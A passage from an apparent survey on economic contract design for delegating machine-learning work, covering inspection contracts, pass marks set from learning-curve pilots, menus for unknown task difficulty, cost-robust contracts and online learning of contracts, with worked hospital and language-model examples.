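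Under certain conditions on the agent's attitude to risk, the best plan has two stopping points. The principal keeps a running tally of how far the results exceed or fall short of what the desired effort should produce. The principal stops testing and pays a bonus if the tally reaches an upper limit, or stops and pays only the base wage if it reaches a lower limit. A hospital could approximate this by testing the model on one case at a time until it was clearly ahead of or behind its target.

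Two levels of pay are therefore optimal here, even though effort is continuous, which favours linear pay in the work of Liu and colleagues. The results differ because a test with two stopping points has only two possible outcomes, while a test of fixed length produces a range of scores. Georgiadis and Szentes note that if the principal had to fix the amount of testing in advance, the best contract would pay a different wage for each result.

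### A cheap test first, a dearer one if needed

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies a simpler, two-stage version. The principal sees a free, coarse result and can then pay for an inspection. The contract fixes in advance which coarse results trigger an inspection and how much the agent receives in each case. The agent's hidden choice is which language model to run, but the same calculation applies to a learner who chooses how much data to collect.

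In the earlier example, the learner can deliver an accuracy of 0.8 for free or 0.9 at a cost of 1, and the principal cares about the average payment. Suppose ten test items are free and ten more are available for a fee. With only the free items, the cheapest contract costs 1.44 on average. A contract that pays only if all 20 answers are correct costs 1.10, so always running the second test is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.34. But the principal can skip the second test if the learner has already made a mistake. A diligent learner gets the first ten right only 35% of the time, so running the second test only when needed saves money as long as it costs less than about 0.98.

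The cost of inspection can also use up the principal's entire gain. In an example from *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, the agent can run a free model that is worth nothing to the principal or a better one that costs 1 and is worth 2. The result the principal sees for free doesn't reveal which model the agent ran, but an inspection costing 1 reveals it with certainty. To get the better model, the principal has to spend 1 on the agent and 1 on the inspection, which leaves it with nothing. If it could see the agent's choice for free, it would keep 1. By contrast, in the standard setting without inspection, the principal sees the result it values for free, and a linear contract guarantees it some fraction of first-best utility.

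### Finding the best inspection plan

A first test with ten items has 11 possible results, so the principal can choose among 2,048 lists of results that trigger an inspection. Once the principal has chosen a list, they can find the best payments with a linear program. Choosing the list is harder, but the paper identifies two kinds of case in which an efficient method exists.

If the agent has only a few actions, the search for an optimal contract is much smaller, because the number of first-test results that trigger an inspection never needs to exceed the number of actions. The problem is also easy if the principal wants the most expensive action and the two tests are independent given the agent's action, as with two random sets of test cases. Then some optimal contract pays for at most one first-test result and one inspection result.

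Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, even if the principal wants only some fixed fraction of the best utility, however small. The proof builds a contract problem from a network of points and lines. Each point is a first-test result, each line is a way of shirking, and inspecting a point exposes only the lines that meet there. To deter all shirking, the principal must inspect enough points to touch every line, and finding the smallest such set is a classic hard problem. Without MLRP, finding the best contract is hard even when the two tests are independent and identical. Neither construction much resembles a classifier test, where the natural choice is to draw independent samples of cases.

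### The trouble with random inspections

A principal could save money by inspecting at random. In the example where inspection consumes the whole gain, the principal could inspect 1% of the time and pay 100 whenever an inspection revealed the better model. The agent would still expect to receive 1 for using that model, but inspections would cost only 0.01 on average, so the principal would keep 0.99. If it inspected 0.1% of the time and paid 1,000, it would keep 0.999.

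Any contract can be improved by making inspections rarer and the prize larger, so no contract is optimal. The nearly perfect contracts are impractical, because the prize soon exceeds any budget and even a slight dislike of risk would deter the agent. Georgiadis and Szentes similarly find that when the agent is only mildly averse to risk, the principal can get arbitrarily close to the first-best by offering a large bonus with a small probability.

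*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* offers two restrictions, either of which ensures that an optimal contract exists. One is that an inspection may lower the agent's pay but never raise it, which suits inspections meant to find faults. In the example, this restriction removes the benefit of randomizing. If the principal inspected half the time, it would have to pay 2 to an agent who passed inspection or was not inspected, and would spend 2.5 in total instead of 2.

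The other restriction is that the principal cannot commit to a probability of inspection. This is realistic, since an agent can hardly verify that a client used the promised probability. The principal will then randomize only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, since otherwise it would always choose the cheaper option. Under either restriction, random inspection never costs more than a fixed inspection plan, and in some cases it costs less.

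### Savings on benchmark data

The paper tests these contracts on data from two benchmarks. In the first, three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, answer general questions. The principal sees for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and can inspect the answer by having a human compare it with one by GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the principal pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, and inspects every short answer, paying $0.47 if the human prefers it. The principal's utility is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt. This figure depends on the assumptions that each answer preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 and that the provider does not simply adjust the length of its answers.

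In the second, six OpenAI models fix bugs in software from the benchmark SWE-Bench, and the principal wants the best of them, GPT-5. The first test has two bugs and the inspection has eight more. Under the best contract, the principal inspects after the agent fixes both bugs if inspections are cheap, only after it fixes neither if they are more expensive, and never if they are more expensive still. Georgiadis and Szentes describe an economic model by Dye (1986) with a similar rule, in which the principal buys a second signal only if the first is low. When the lengths of the two tests were also varied, the cheapest combination was a first test of 3 bugs and an inspection of 17.

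## What if the principal does not know what accuracy is attainable?

How well a test score reflects on the learner's work depends on the hidden state, which is the best accuracy the task allows. Suppose the hospital's new model scores 0.85. On the hospital's task, where n examples yield an accuracy of 0.95 − 10/n, a learner can reach that score with 100 examples, which cost $20. On a harder task where accuracy can never exceed 0.86, the same score takes 1,000 examples and costs $200. A score of 0.85 is therefore poor work on the hospital's task, even though it is the score the hospital would order on the harder task if it could watch the learner.

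A pass mark set for the wrong task will be too high or too low. If the hospital offers $200 for an accuracy of 0.94 and the task is hard, the learner cannot pass however much data it collects, so it delivers the guessing model. If the hospital offers $200 for an accuracy of 0.85 and the task is easy, the learner collects 100 examples and keeps $180.

The linear contract that can be written without knowing the limit avoids both failures when labels are cheap, but it is expensive. A principal who wants to use pass marks can estimate the learning curve beforehand, as Saig and colleagues propose, or write a contract that works for several levels of difficulty, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do.

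### Estimating the curve from a pilot

Saig and colleagues give the principal a small *pilot set* of k labelled examples. The principal uses it as follows:

1. It trains models on small parts of the pilot set and records their accuracies.
2. It fits the curve a − b·n^(−c) to these accuracies, where a is the estimated limit.
3. It extends the curve to the larger training sets that the learner might collect, and uses the binomial distribution to work out the odds of each test score.
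4. It tries every pass mark with a fixed budget, predicts how the learner would respond to each, and keeps the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

The simulated learner then chooses its training-set size using the real learning curve, which comes from the handwritten-digit database described earlier. The fitted curve always rises with n, so the estimated odds satisfy MLRP even where the real ones may not.

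The principal also has to decide how to divide the pilot set. It can train several models at each training-set size and average their results to reduce random variation, or train one model per size and have enough examples for larger sets. With the database's training-set sizes, 1,000 pilot examples are enough for sets of up to 256 examples with one model per size, but only up to 64 with five. Saig and colleagues compared one, three and five models per size, and found that reaching larger sizes mattered much more than averaging.

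*Scaling laws* describe how a model improves with its size, data or computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that fitting such a law is like drawing a straight line through points on a logarithmic scale. An error at a point near the middle of the range has little effect on where the line ends up, so a few widely spaced sizes should be more informative than many similar ones.

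How a pilot spends its budget can also greatly affect its cost. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) started training models of many sizes and repeatedly stopped the least promising ones. They obtained accurate scaling laws with up to 98.7% less computation than training every model in full. Their budget was for computation, though, whereas a hospital's pilot mostly uses up labels.

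### What the pilot buys

Saig and colleagues measure the benefit of delegating by dividing the number of examples the learner collects by the number in the pilot set. With one model per size, this ratio starts at about 10, rises to about 30 with 190 pilot examples, and falls back to about 10 with 1,000. So a principal with 190 labelled examples could get a model trained on about 5,700.

The ratio later falls even though the learner collects more data, since ten times 1,000 is 10,000 examples, which is more than 5,700. The fixed budget limits how much data the learner will collect, so the ratio has to fall eventually as the pilot set grows. The ratio measures how much data the principal gains, but not whether the deal is good value, because it ignores the payment to the learner.

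### Why overestimating is worse than underestimating

Saig and colleagues also compared the error in each extrapolated curve with the accuracy the principal lost because of it. The loss grew gradually with the error when the principal underestimated the curve, but even a slight overestimate made accuracy collapse, because the learner's best response was then to use the smallest training set available.

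Overestimating the attainable accuracy can be much worse for the hospital than underestimating it, even when the test measures accuracy exactly. Suppose the hospital has $200, enough for 1,000 examples, which give an accuracy of 0.94. If it underestimates the attainable accuracy by one percentage point, it sets the pass mark at 0.93. The learner collects 500 examples, delivers 0.93 and keeps $100, so the hospital loses one point of accuracy. If the hospital instead overestimates by 0.2 points, it sets the pass mark at 0.942. Passing now takes 1,250 examples, which cost $250. The learner would lose $50, so it collects nothing and the hospital gets a model that is right half the time.

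With a shorter test, luck gives the hospital a little room for error. If it pays $250 for passing a 100-item test, the learner responds to different pass marks like this:

| Pass mark | Examples collected | Accuracy | Chance of passing | Learner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 200 | 0.900 | 96% | $200 |
| 90 | 350 | 0.921 | 84% | $140 |
| 93 | 440 | 0.927 | 56% | $51 |
| 94 | 430 | 0.927 | 40% | $13 |
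| 95 | 0 | 0.500 | almost 0 | $0 |

A hospital that wants the most accurate model for its $250 should choose a pass mark of 93. Setting it eight points too low lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points, while setting it two points too high lowers accuracy by 43. Raising the pass mark reduces the learner's profit long before it changes how much work the learner does, so the hospital can't tell from the model's accuracy that it is close to this drop.

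The way the experiments break ties probably makes the collapse more abrupt. The simulated learner chooses from a short list of training-set sizes, so several pass marks often lead to the same choice. Saig and colleagues use the highest of these pass marks for numerical stability, but it also leaves the least room for error. A cautious principal would choose a lower one. This fits their general advice to tolerate underestimates and do whatever it takes to avoid overestimates.

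### How well learning curves extrapolate

This advice is hard to follow if the principal can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low. Near the limit, small errors in estimating accuracy also lead to large errors in estimating how much data is needed, according to *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022). On the hospital's curve, an accuracy of 0.94 takes 1,000 examples and 0.945 takes 2,000.

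Recent medical studies show how much forecast quality varies. In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which medical images to label next. For each method, they fitted a curve to the first 30% of the planned labels and predicted how many labels the method would need to reach a target. For fetal ultrasound images, six of the nine curves levelled off within one percentage point of the accuracy the model reached with every image labelled.

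For skin lesions, most of the fitted limits were 100%, although the models reached only about 75% with every image labelled. The curve for one method predicted an accuracy of 75% with 3,731 labels, but all 4,953 labels produced only 74.3%. A contract that set its pass mark at 75% and paid for 3,731 labels would have made the learner give up. One of the nine fitted limits was too low, at 55% for a method that reached 69%. Machnio and colleagues use the forecasts to choose between methods, which can work even if every forecast is too high, but setting a pass mark requires an accurate forecast of the level itself.

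*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the learning curve at about 50 examples correlates strongly with the level at which performance plateaus. This correlation helps to rank tasks by difficulty, but the predicted levels could still all be a few points too high.

Data from similar tasks can improve a forecast. Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*, predict diagnoses and other medical outcomes from the activity of patients' genes. They used pilots of 30 people to forecast the correlation between their model's predictions and the actual outcomes in the full study. Across 64 tasks, an ordinary power-law fit was off by 0.26 on average. When they used earlier studies as a guide to which curves were plausible,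 the error fell to 0.18. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also reports that extrapolation varies in accuracy and works better with similar external data.

An average error of 0.18 is still far too large for setting a precise pass mark. But Wang and colleagues also give a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain the true result 80% of the time and did so 75% of the time. A principal could base its pass mark on the bottom of such a range. If the misses were split evenly above and below the range, the true result would fall below it about one time in eight.

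Sometimes a power law is a poor fit for the learning curve. Yan and colleagues found that its typical squared error on the points used for fitting was more than ten times as large when performance sometimes got worse with more data as when it did not. Standardising the input data removed most of these irregularities for neural networks, but did not help most other algorithms.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and these laws predicted the performance of a model with 268 million. When extrapolated further, laws fitted to different samples of training runs gave widely different estimates of the *irreducible error*, the part that no increase in scale removes. This error corresponds to the limit the hospital wants to know, and estimates of it become reliable only once the curve has begun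 to flatten. For classifiers, general methods of estimating the best possible accuracy need almost as much data as training a model that achieves it, according to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

To set a pass mark, the principal needs to predict only the accuracy at the target size, which is easier than predicting the limit if the target is close to the pilot size. In the experiments of Saig and colleagues, the target was much larger. With 190 pilot examples and one model per size, the largest pilot training set had 64 examples, and the learner went on to collect about 90 times as many. The contracts still worked well, but this evidence comes only from handwritten digits.

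The pilot also has to resemble the learner's own training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed to try about 256 combinations of training settings at each model size to get an accurate law, and saw no law with only four. A hospital that tunes its pilot models poorly may therefore learn little about what a specialist could achieve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 language tasks. On some tasks, the trend changed completely between two studies that used the same training text but differed in details such as the model's design. Saig and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that both sides use the same, known training algorithm.

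### A menu for easy and hard tasks

In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the principal has a list of possible values θ_1, θ_2, … for the lowest achievable error, and a probability ν_i for each. The learner knows which value is correct. The principal offers a menu of accuracies and payments, with the pair (a_i, t_i) intended for a task whose lowest error is θ_i. The test is long enough to measure accuracy almost exactly.

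Let n_i be the number of examples that yield accuracy a_i when the lowest error is θ_i, and let n_ij be the number that yield a_j, the accuracy intended for another task, when the lowest error is still θ_i. Each example costs α. The menu has to satisfy two kinds of condition:

- Participation: t_i ≥ α·n_i for every i
- Incentive: t_i − α·n_i ≥ t_j − α·n_ij for every i and j

The participation condition ensures that the learner never loses money by choosing the intended pair. The incentive condition ensures that it never earns more by choosing another one. If a_j is out of reach when the lowest error is θ_i, the learner can't choose it and the principal can ignore that condition. Within these limits, the principal maximizes its average utility:

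sum over i of ν_i · (a_i − β·t_i)

This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The number of incentive conditions grows with the square of the number of possible difficulties. The learner never has to declare how hard the task is. A menu with two pairs works like a contract with two pass marks and a larger payment for the higher one.

### The price of not knowing the difficulty

Suppose the hospital thinks its task is equally likely to be easy, with an accuracy limit of 0.95, or hard, with a limit of 0.86. If it knew which, it would order 1,000 examples and pay $200 in either case, reaching an accuracy of 0.94 on the easy task or 0.85 on the hard one.

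The hospital cannot simply offer these two pairs as a menu. On the easy task, the learner would break even by delivering 0.94, but could make a $180 profit by collecting only 100 examples and delivering 0.85. To get 0.94, the hospital has to pay at least $380, so that the learner makes at least as much profit as it would by delivering 0.85. Economists call this profit an *information rent*, because the learner earns it by knowing something the principal does not.

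The rent depends on what the hospital asks for on the hard task. An accuracy that takes n examples on the hard task takes only n / (1 + Δn/d) on the easy one, where Δ is the difference between the two limits (0.09) and d is 10 on the hospital's curve. The rent is therefore

α · (n − n / (1 + Δn/d))

Asking for less on the hard task reduces the rent on the easy one. Each example the hospital gives up saves 20 cents if the task is hard. If the task is easy, it saves almost 20 cents in rent. With even odds, an example on the hard task thus costs the hospital nearly twice its normal price, and the best number falls from 1,000 to about 1,000/√2. The exact solution satisfies

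d/n² = αβ · (2 − 1 / (1 + Δn/d)²)

which gives 710 examples. The best menu is:

| Task | Accuracy | Payment | Examples | Learner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.940 | $323 | 1,000 | $123 |
| Hard | 0.846 | $142 | 710 | $0 |

Economists call the cut from 1,000 to 710 *downward distortion*. The hospital asks for less than the first-best amount on the hard task so that the learner gains less by treating an easy task as a hard one. It asks for the full first-best amount on the easy task because there is no easier task on which a learner could exploit that offer. The distortion grows with the hospital's confidence that the task is easy. If the hospital thought an easy task was 90% likely, it would ask for only about 326 examples on the hard task, and the rent would fall to $49.

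In this example, offering a second pass mark matters far more than distorting the accuracies. The best menu gives the hospital an average utility of 0.881, compared with 0.885 in the first-best. A menu with undistorted accuracies, which pays $200 for 0.85 and $380 for 0.94, gives it 0.8805, so the distortion is worth about $17 per deal. A contract that paid $200 for 0.94 and nothing for less would give it 0.715, because the learner would give up whenever the task was hard.

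The menu works less well on tests of realistic length, because the learner can fail them by chance. On the hard task the learner makes no profit even if it is certain to pass, so the hospital has to lower the pass marks or pay more, as with the first-best contract on a noisy test.

### When the learner finds out along the way

A provider rarely knows how hard a task is before collecting data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore also consider a provider that discovers the difficulty as it works. Its response to an arbitrary contract would depend on how it learns, which the principal is unlikely to know. They therefore propose two simple contracts whose effects are easier to predict.

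A *separating contract* is a menu in which every option requires enough examples for the learner to work out which task it has. The learner collects the smaller amount, infers the difficulty, and then stops or continues. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that telling two tasks apart takes k/Δ² examples, where a smaller constant k means a more efficient learner. This k is not the size of the pilot set. Halving the difference Δ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

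A *pooling contract* sets one pass mark and offers enough to cover the cost of reaching it on the hard task. The learner doesn't need to know the difficulty in advance. It first collects enough examples for the easy task, and if the model falls short, it continues because the payment more than covers the remaining cost. The best pooling contract is the first-best contract for the hard task, however likely the hospital thinks each task is. In the example, the hospital pays $200 for an accuracy of 0.85. It gives up the higher accuracy that an easy task would allow, but avoids paying for data whose only use is to reveal the difficulty.

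The principal chooses whichever contract gives it the higher utility. If k is 1, the easy task still has a limit of 0.95 and the odds are even, the hospital's average utility depends on the difference between the tasks as follows:

| Difference in attainable accuracy | Examples needed to tell the tasks apart | Separating contract | Pooling contract | Menu, if the learner knows the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
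| 1 point | 10,000 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| 3 points | 1,111 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| 9 points | 123 | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.881 |

If the difference is nine points, the extra condition costs the hospital nothing, because the learner would collect more than 123 examples anyway. If the difference is one point, the hospital would have to buy ten times as much data as it wants to meet the condition, but would lose very little by treating the two tasks alike. The loss is greatest at around two points, where the difference is big enough to matter but expensive to detect. The numerical results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues follow the same pattern, and the worst-case loss in them grows as the learner becomes less efficient at telling the tasks apart.

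### What each answer asks of the principal

To run a pilot, the hospital needs labelled examples and enough skill to train models about as well as the learner would, and it may not have these. The menu requires no training, but the hospital has to know the shape of the learning curve (d and p in the power law), list the possible limits and judge how likely each one is. The menu also requires a longer test than the pilot method, which can allow for the noise in a short test. Both approaches assume that the principal knows what an example costs the learner.

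A single pass mark based on a pilot is cheap if the pilot's estimate is right or slightly low, but nearly worthless if the estimate is too high. A menu costs more whenever the task is easy, but still gets the principal a reasonable model when the task is hard. The $123 rent in the example is in effect what the principal pays to insure against an overestimate.

A principal with a pilot set could use the range of plausible forecasts, not just the best guess, to set the pass marks and their odds. For skin lesions, a second pass mark of perhaps 70% would have given the learner a reason to keep working after 75% proved unattainable.

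## What if the principal does not know what effort costs the learner?

A pass mark depends on how well the test separates good work from bad, but the payment for reaching it also depends on the learner's costs. In the two-level formula of Saig and colleagues, the payment is the extra cost of hard work divided by the total variation distance. A pilot can help the hospital estimate the distance, but it gives little information about the cost. The cost depends on the provider's wages, its bulk prices for labels and any data left over from earlier jobs, and the provider has no reason to reveal any of these.

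A principal who overestimates the cost of effort only wastes money, but one who underestimates it gets no effort at all. On the ten-item test, a lazy learner has an accuracy of 0.8 and a diligent one 0.9. A hospital that believes hard work costs 1 offers 2.78 for nine or more correct answers, so that working hard raises the learner's expected pay by 1. If hard work actually costs 1.2, the learner makes no effort and delivers the model with 0.8 accuracy. If it costs 0.5, the learner works hard, but an offer of 1.39 would have been enough.

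With two effort levels, a hospital that knows an upper limit on the cost of effort can put that limit into the formula. With more levels, it also has to allow for what the intermediate levels might cost.

### A contract for any costs below a limit

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies a principal who knows the distribution matrix but not the costs. The principal wants the learner to choose the most expensive effort level. It knows that this level costs at most b more than the cheapest one, and that costs never fall as effort rises. A contract is *cost-robust* if the learner chooses the most expensive level under any costs that meet these two conditions.

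The principal only has to consider one of the infinitely many lists of costs that fit this description. An alternative tempts the learner more as it gets cheaper, so in the worst case the target effort level costs b and every other level is free. A contract that works in this case also works for all the other lists.

When all the alternatives cost the same, only their score distributions matter. The principal's problem is then equivalent to a *composite hypothesis test*, which decides whether a score came from the target effort or from any of several cheaper ones. Its type-1 error rate is the highest chance that any of the cheaper efforts passes. A *minimax* test makes the worst-case risk as small as possible, and each of the principal's two aims has its own measure of risk:

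- For the min-budget contract, the risk R is the type-1 error rate plus the type-2 error rate. The largest payment is b / (1 − R).
- For the min-pay contract, the risk ρ is the type-1 error rate divided by the target effort's chance of passing. The expected payment is b / (1 − ρ).

In both cases, the payment for each score is a constant times the probability that the best test passes that score. With only one cheaper effort level, the first result reduces to the equivalence between contracts and tests for two effort levels.

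Not knowing the costs makes the contract simpler. If the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) holds, the cost-robust min-budget contract is a threshold contract for any number of effort levels. When the principal knows the costs, guaranteeing a threshold contract also requires diminishing returns.

### Three effort levels with a hidden middle cost

In the earlier example with three effort levels, the accuracies were 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 and the costs were 0, 0.45 and 1. Suppose the hospital now knows only that high effort costs at most 1 more than low effort.

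With a pass mark of eight out of ten, medium effort is the hardest to tell apart from high, so the two error rates are 0.262 and 0.322. They sum to 0.584, so the payment is 1/(1 − 0.584), or about 2.40. For the min-pay contract, the best test passes only a perfect score, which is about 12.5% as likely with medium effort as with high.

| Contract | Payments | Largest payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
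| Min-budget, costs known | 1.46 for 8 or more, 1.10 for 7 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| Min-budget, only the limit known | 2.40 for 8 or more | 2.40 | 1.63 |
| Min-pay, costs known | 9.40 for 10 | 9.40 | 1.01 |
| Min-pay, only the limit known | 10.65 for 10 | 10.65 | 1.14 |

If the hospital does not know what medium effort costs the learner, the minimum budget rises by 65%, but the minimum expected payment rises by only 13%. A learner who makes a medium effort hardly ever gets a perfect score, so treating that effort as free adds little to what the hospital expects to pay.

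Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen also show that if the target costs between a and b more than each alternative, the cost-robust budget is at most b/a times the budget the principal would need if it knew the costs. In the example, b/a is 1/0.55, or about 1.82.

This limit is tight, and it can be large. Suppose a test has one item, which a learner always fails with low effort, passes 90% of the time with medium effort and always passes with high effort. If the costs are 0, 0.8 and 1, a hospital that knows them can get high effort by offering 2 for a pass. A hospital that knows only that no effort level costs more than 1 has to offer 10.

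Data collection is an especially bad case because a learner can stop one example short of the target. A cost-robust contract for 1,000 examples on the hospital's learning curve has to deter the learner from collecting only 999, as if those 999 were free. With a 100-item test, the hospital would have to offer more than $1 million for $200 worth of data.

A hospital usually knows more than a single limit. If every label costs about the same, only the price of a label is unknown, and a contract that buys the largest training set at the highest plausible price also does so at any lower price. In the three-level example, suppose the hospital knows that medium effort costs 45% as much as high effort. The contract with a maximum of 1.46 then works for any cost of high effort up to 1, so the hospital avoids the 65% increase.

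### Paying for the better language model

The experiments in the 2024 paper concern a provider's hidden choice of which finished language model to run, rather than how to train one. A client who pays by the token cannot easily tell whether the provider has switched to a cheaper model. The provider can choose from Meta's Llama 2 or CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the client wants the largest.

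The first experiment uses two sets of programming problems, MBPP (974 entry-level problems) and HumanEval (164 handwritten ones). An answer either passes all its tests or fails, and the best contract pays a fixed sum for a pass. When the client knows only the range of costs, this sum rises by 14.9% on MBPP and 14.7% on HumanEval. MBPP is easier but requires the larger payment because the three models' pass rates are closer together on it.

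The increases are small partly because the two cheaper models cost nearly the same to run. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen estimate electricity costs of about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens. The largest model costs $0.46 more than the smallest and $0.40 more than the middle one, and the ratio of these differences is about 1.15. If the middle model cost $0.55, the ratio would be about 5, and the client could need up to five times the budget.

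In the second experiment, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 conversational prompts from 1 to 10. The contracts below never pay less for a higher score, and all amounts are in dollars per million tokens:

| What the client minimizes | Costs known | Only the range known |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | 4.19 | 4.82 |
| Largest payment | 6.16 | 6.63 |
| Standard deviation of the payment | 1.71 | 1.83 |

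The paper gives the increases as 15%, 1.7% and 6.7%. The second figure doesn't match the payments, which rise by about 7.6%, but the extra cost of robustness is modest either way.

Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the one with the smallest maximum payment has three levels: nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for intermediate ones and a bonus for the highest. It requires a smaller budget than any threshold contract, which would be impossible if GPT-4's scores satisfied MLRP. Letting the payment fall as the score rises would reduce the maximum from 6.63 to 3.91, but would encourage sabotage.

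Every contract in the table has an expected payment more than six times the $0.64 of electricity it takes to run the largest model. The payments are this high because the client pays for each answer separately, and a single score is weak evidence of which model produced the answer. Two later studies of the same hidden choice of model, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* and the work of Sreenivas and Larson, go back to calculating contracts from the agent's costs.

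### When covering every provider costs too much

A cost-robust contract motivates even the provider whose costs are highest, but a client who deals with many providers may do better by letting some of them shirk.

Suppose that in the two-level example, the cost of hard work is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across providers, and that the better model is worth 3 more to the hospital than the free one. The hospital cares about the average payment, so it pays only for a perfect score. To get every provider to work hard, it has to offer 8.29, and its average gain over using the free model without paying is only 0.11. If it offers 4.37, 53% of providers work hard, but its average gain rises to 0.56.

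The hospital can work this out only if it knows how costs vary among providers. Otherwise, it has to try different contracts and learn from the scores. Researchers evaluate this learning by *regret*, the total utility the principal loses over T deals compared with using the best single contract throughout.

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) uses outsourced classifier training as its example. A different provider can arrive for each deal, and it chooses between high and low effort. The provider's cost is a publicly known amount for the chosen effort level, multiplied by θ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the provider knows. The principal knows the probability of each score under both effort levels but does not see which level the provider chooses. It announces a contract, observes a score and moves on to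 the next provider.

Even if the providers' costs follow no pattern, the principal can keep its regret over T deals to the order of T^(2/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate. The average regret per deal therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many deals. The rate doesn't depend on how many scores the test can produce.

### Searching for one number instead of eleven

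A contract for a ten-item test contains 11 payments, and trying even a few values of each would mean checking an enormous number of contracts. Poiani and colleagues avoid this because whether a provider works hard depends on only one feature of the contract, the extra pay it can expect for doing so. For each amount of extra pay, the principal can use a linear program to find the cheapest contract that provides it, and then only has to search for the best amount.

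The principal tries a limited number of amounts of extra pay, but they should not be evenly spaced. In the ten-item example, each unit of extra pay costs the hospital 1.44 on average while it can still raise the prize for a perfect score. Once that prize reaches the maximum payment, the hospital must also pay for nine correct answers, and each further unit costs 3.26. With other score distributions, the jump can be arbitrarily large, so similar amounts of extra pay can differ greatly in cost. Poiani and colleagues instead choose the contracts so that the expected payment to a diligent provider rises by the same small step ε from one contract to the next.

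This leaves about 1/ε contracts, which the principal can compare with a *bandit algorithm*, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. Using only these contracts loses up to about ε per deal, or εT in total, and finding the best of them loses about another √(T/ε). The two losses balance when ε is T^(−1/3), which gives the T^(2/3) rate.

If all providers share the same hidden cost, regret falls to about √T. The principal can then find the cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It has to pay slightly more than its final estimate suggests, because if the estimate were too low, providers would not make the effort on any later deal. This assumes that each provider cares only about the current deal. A provider that expected to return might hide its costs to get better terms later.

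### When the principal knows almost nothing

*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) drops nearly all these assumptions. The principal doesn't know what actions providers can take, what the actions cost or how they affect the score. It knows only how much it values each outcome and that providers come at random from a fixed population. With m possible outcomes, the best achievable regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

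The learning method reaches this rate by using regularities in how providers respond to payments. Adding the same amount to every payment changes no provider's incentives, so only m − 1 differences between payments affect their choices. Although a small change in pay can make providers abruptly switch actions, raising the payment for one outcome alone never makes that outcome less likely. The method therefore searches over pairs of a contract and the response to it, because profit varies more smoothly with the pair than with the contract alone.

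The result improves on an earlier general bound by Zhu and colleagues (2023), whose proof that learning must be slow also had a gap when there were more than two outcomes. Zhu and colleagues found a much faster rate for linear contracts, which Dütting and colleagues report in their survey. The rates imply very different amounts of experience:

| What the principal has to learn | Regret | Increase in deals needed to halve the average loss |
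|---|---|---|
| One cost shared by all providers, two effort levels | T^(1/2) | 4 times |
| The best contract for varying costs, two effort levels | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| The best linear contract, almost nothing known | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| The best contract on pass or fail, almost nothing known | T^(2/3) | 8 times |
| The best contract on a ten-item test, almost nothing known | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times |

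A ten-item test has 11 possible scores, which explains the last row. The hospital could learn much faster by recording only whether the model passed, but it would have to choose the pass mark in advance and might choose badly. Ai and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which finer categories can make the best contract better but also harder to find.

The 4,096 figure is a worst case, and its proof relies on actions designed to be hard to find. Ordinary learning curves are more regular, but researchers do not yet know how much this helps. Dütting and colleagues list as an open problem whether MLRP would prevent learning from slowing down so sharply as the number of outcomes grows. The T^(2/3) rate for varying costs is known only for exactly two effort levels, and Poiani and colleagues leave the case of three or more open.

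Few hospitals buy enough classifiers to learn this way, but a labelling platform that hires thousands of workers could. Poiani and colleagues use such a platform as their second example.

### When the provider writes the contract

In practice, the provider often sets the terms. Cloud services such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker publish prices for training a model, and the client chooses an option. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) models this arrangement, in which the party that does the hidden work also designs the payments.

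The provider offers a menu. Each option names an amount of work and a price for each possible test result. The client picks an option or walks away, the provider does some amount of work, and the client pays the price that matches the result. The provider knows its own costs but not how much a particular client values accuracy. To maximize its profit, it needs a menu that meets three conditions:

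- Given the prices in an option, doing the promised work is at least as profitable for the provider as doing any other amount.
- Each kind of client prefers the option intended for it.
- No client expects to lose by accepting its option.

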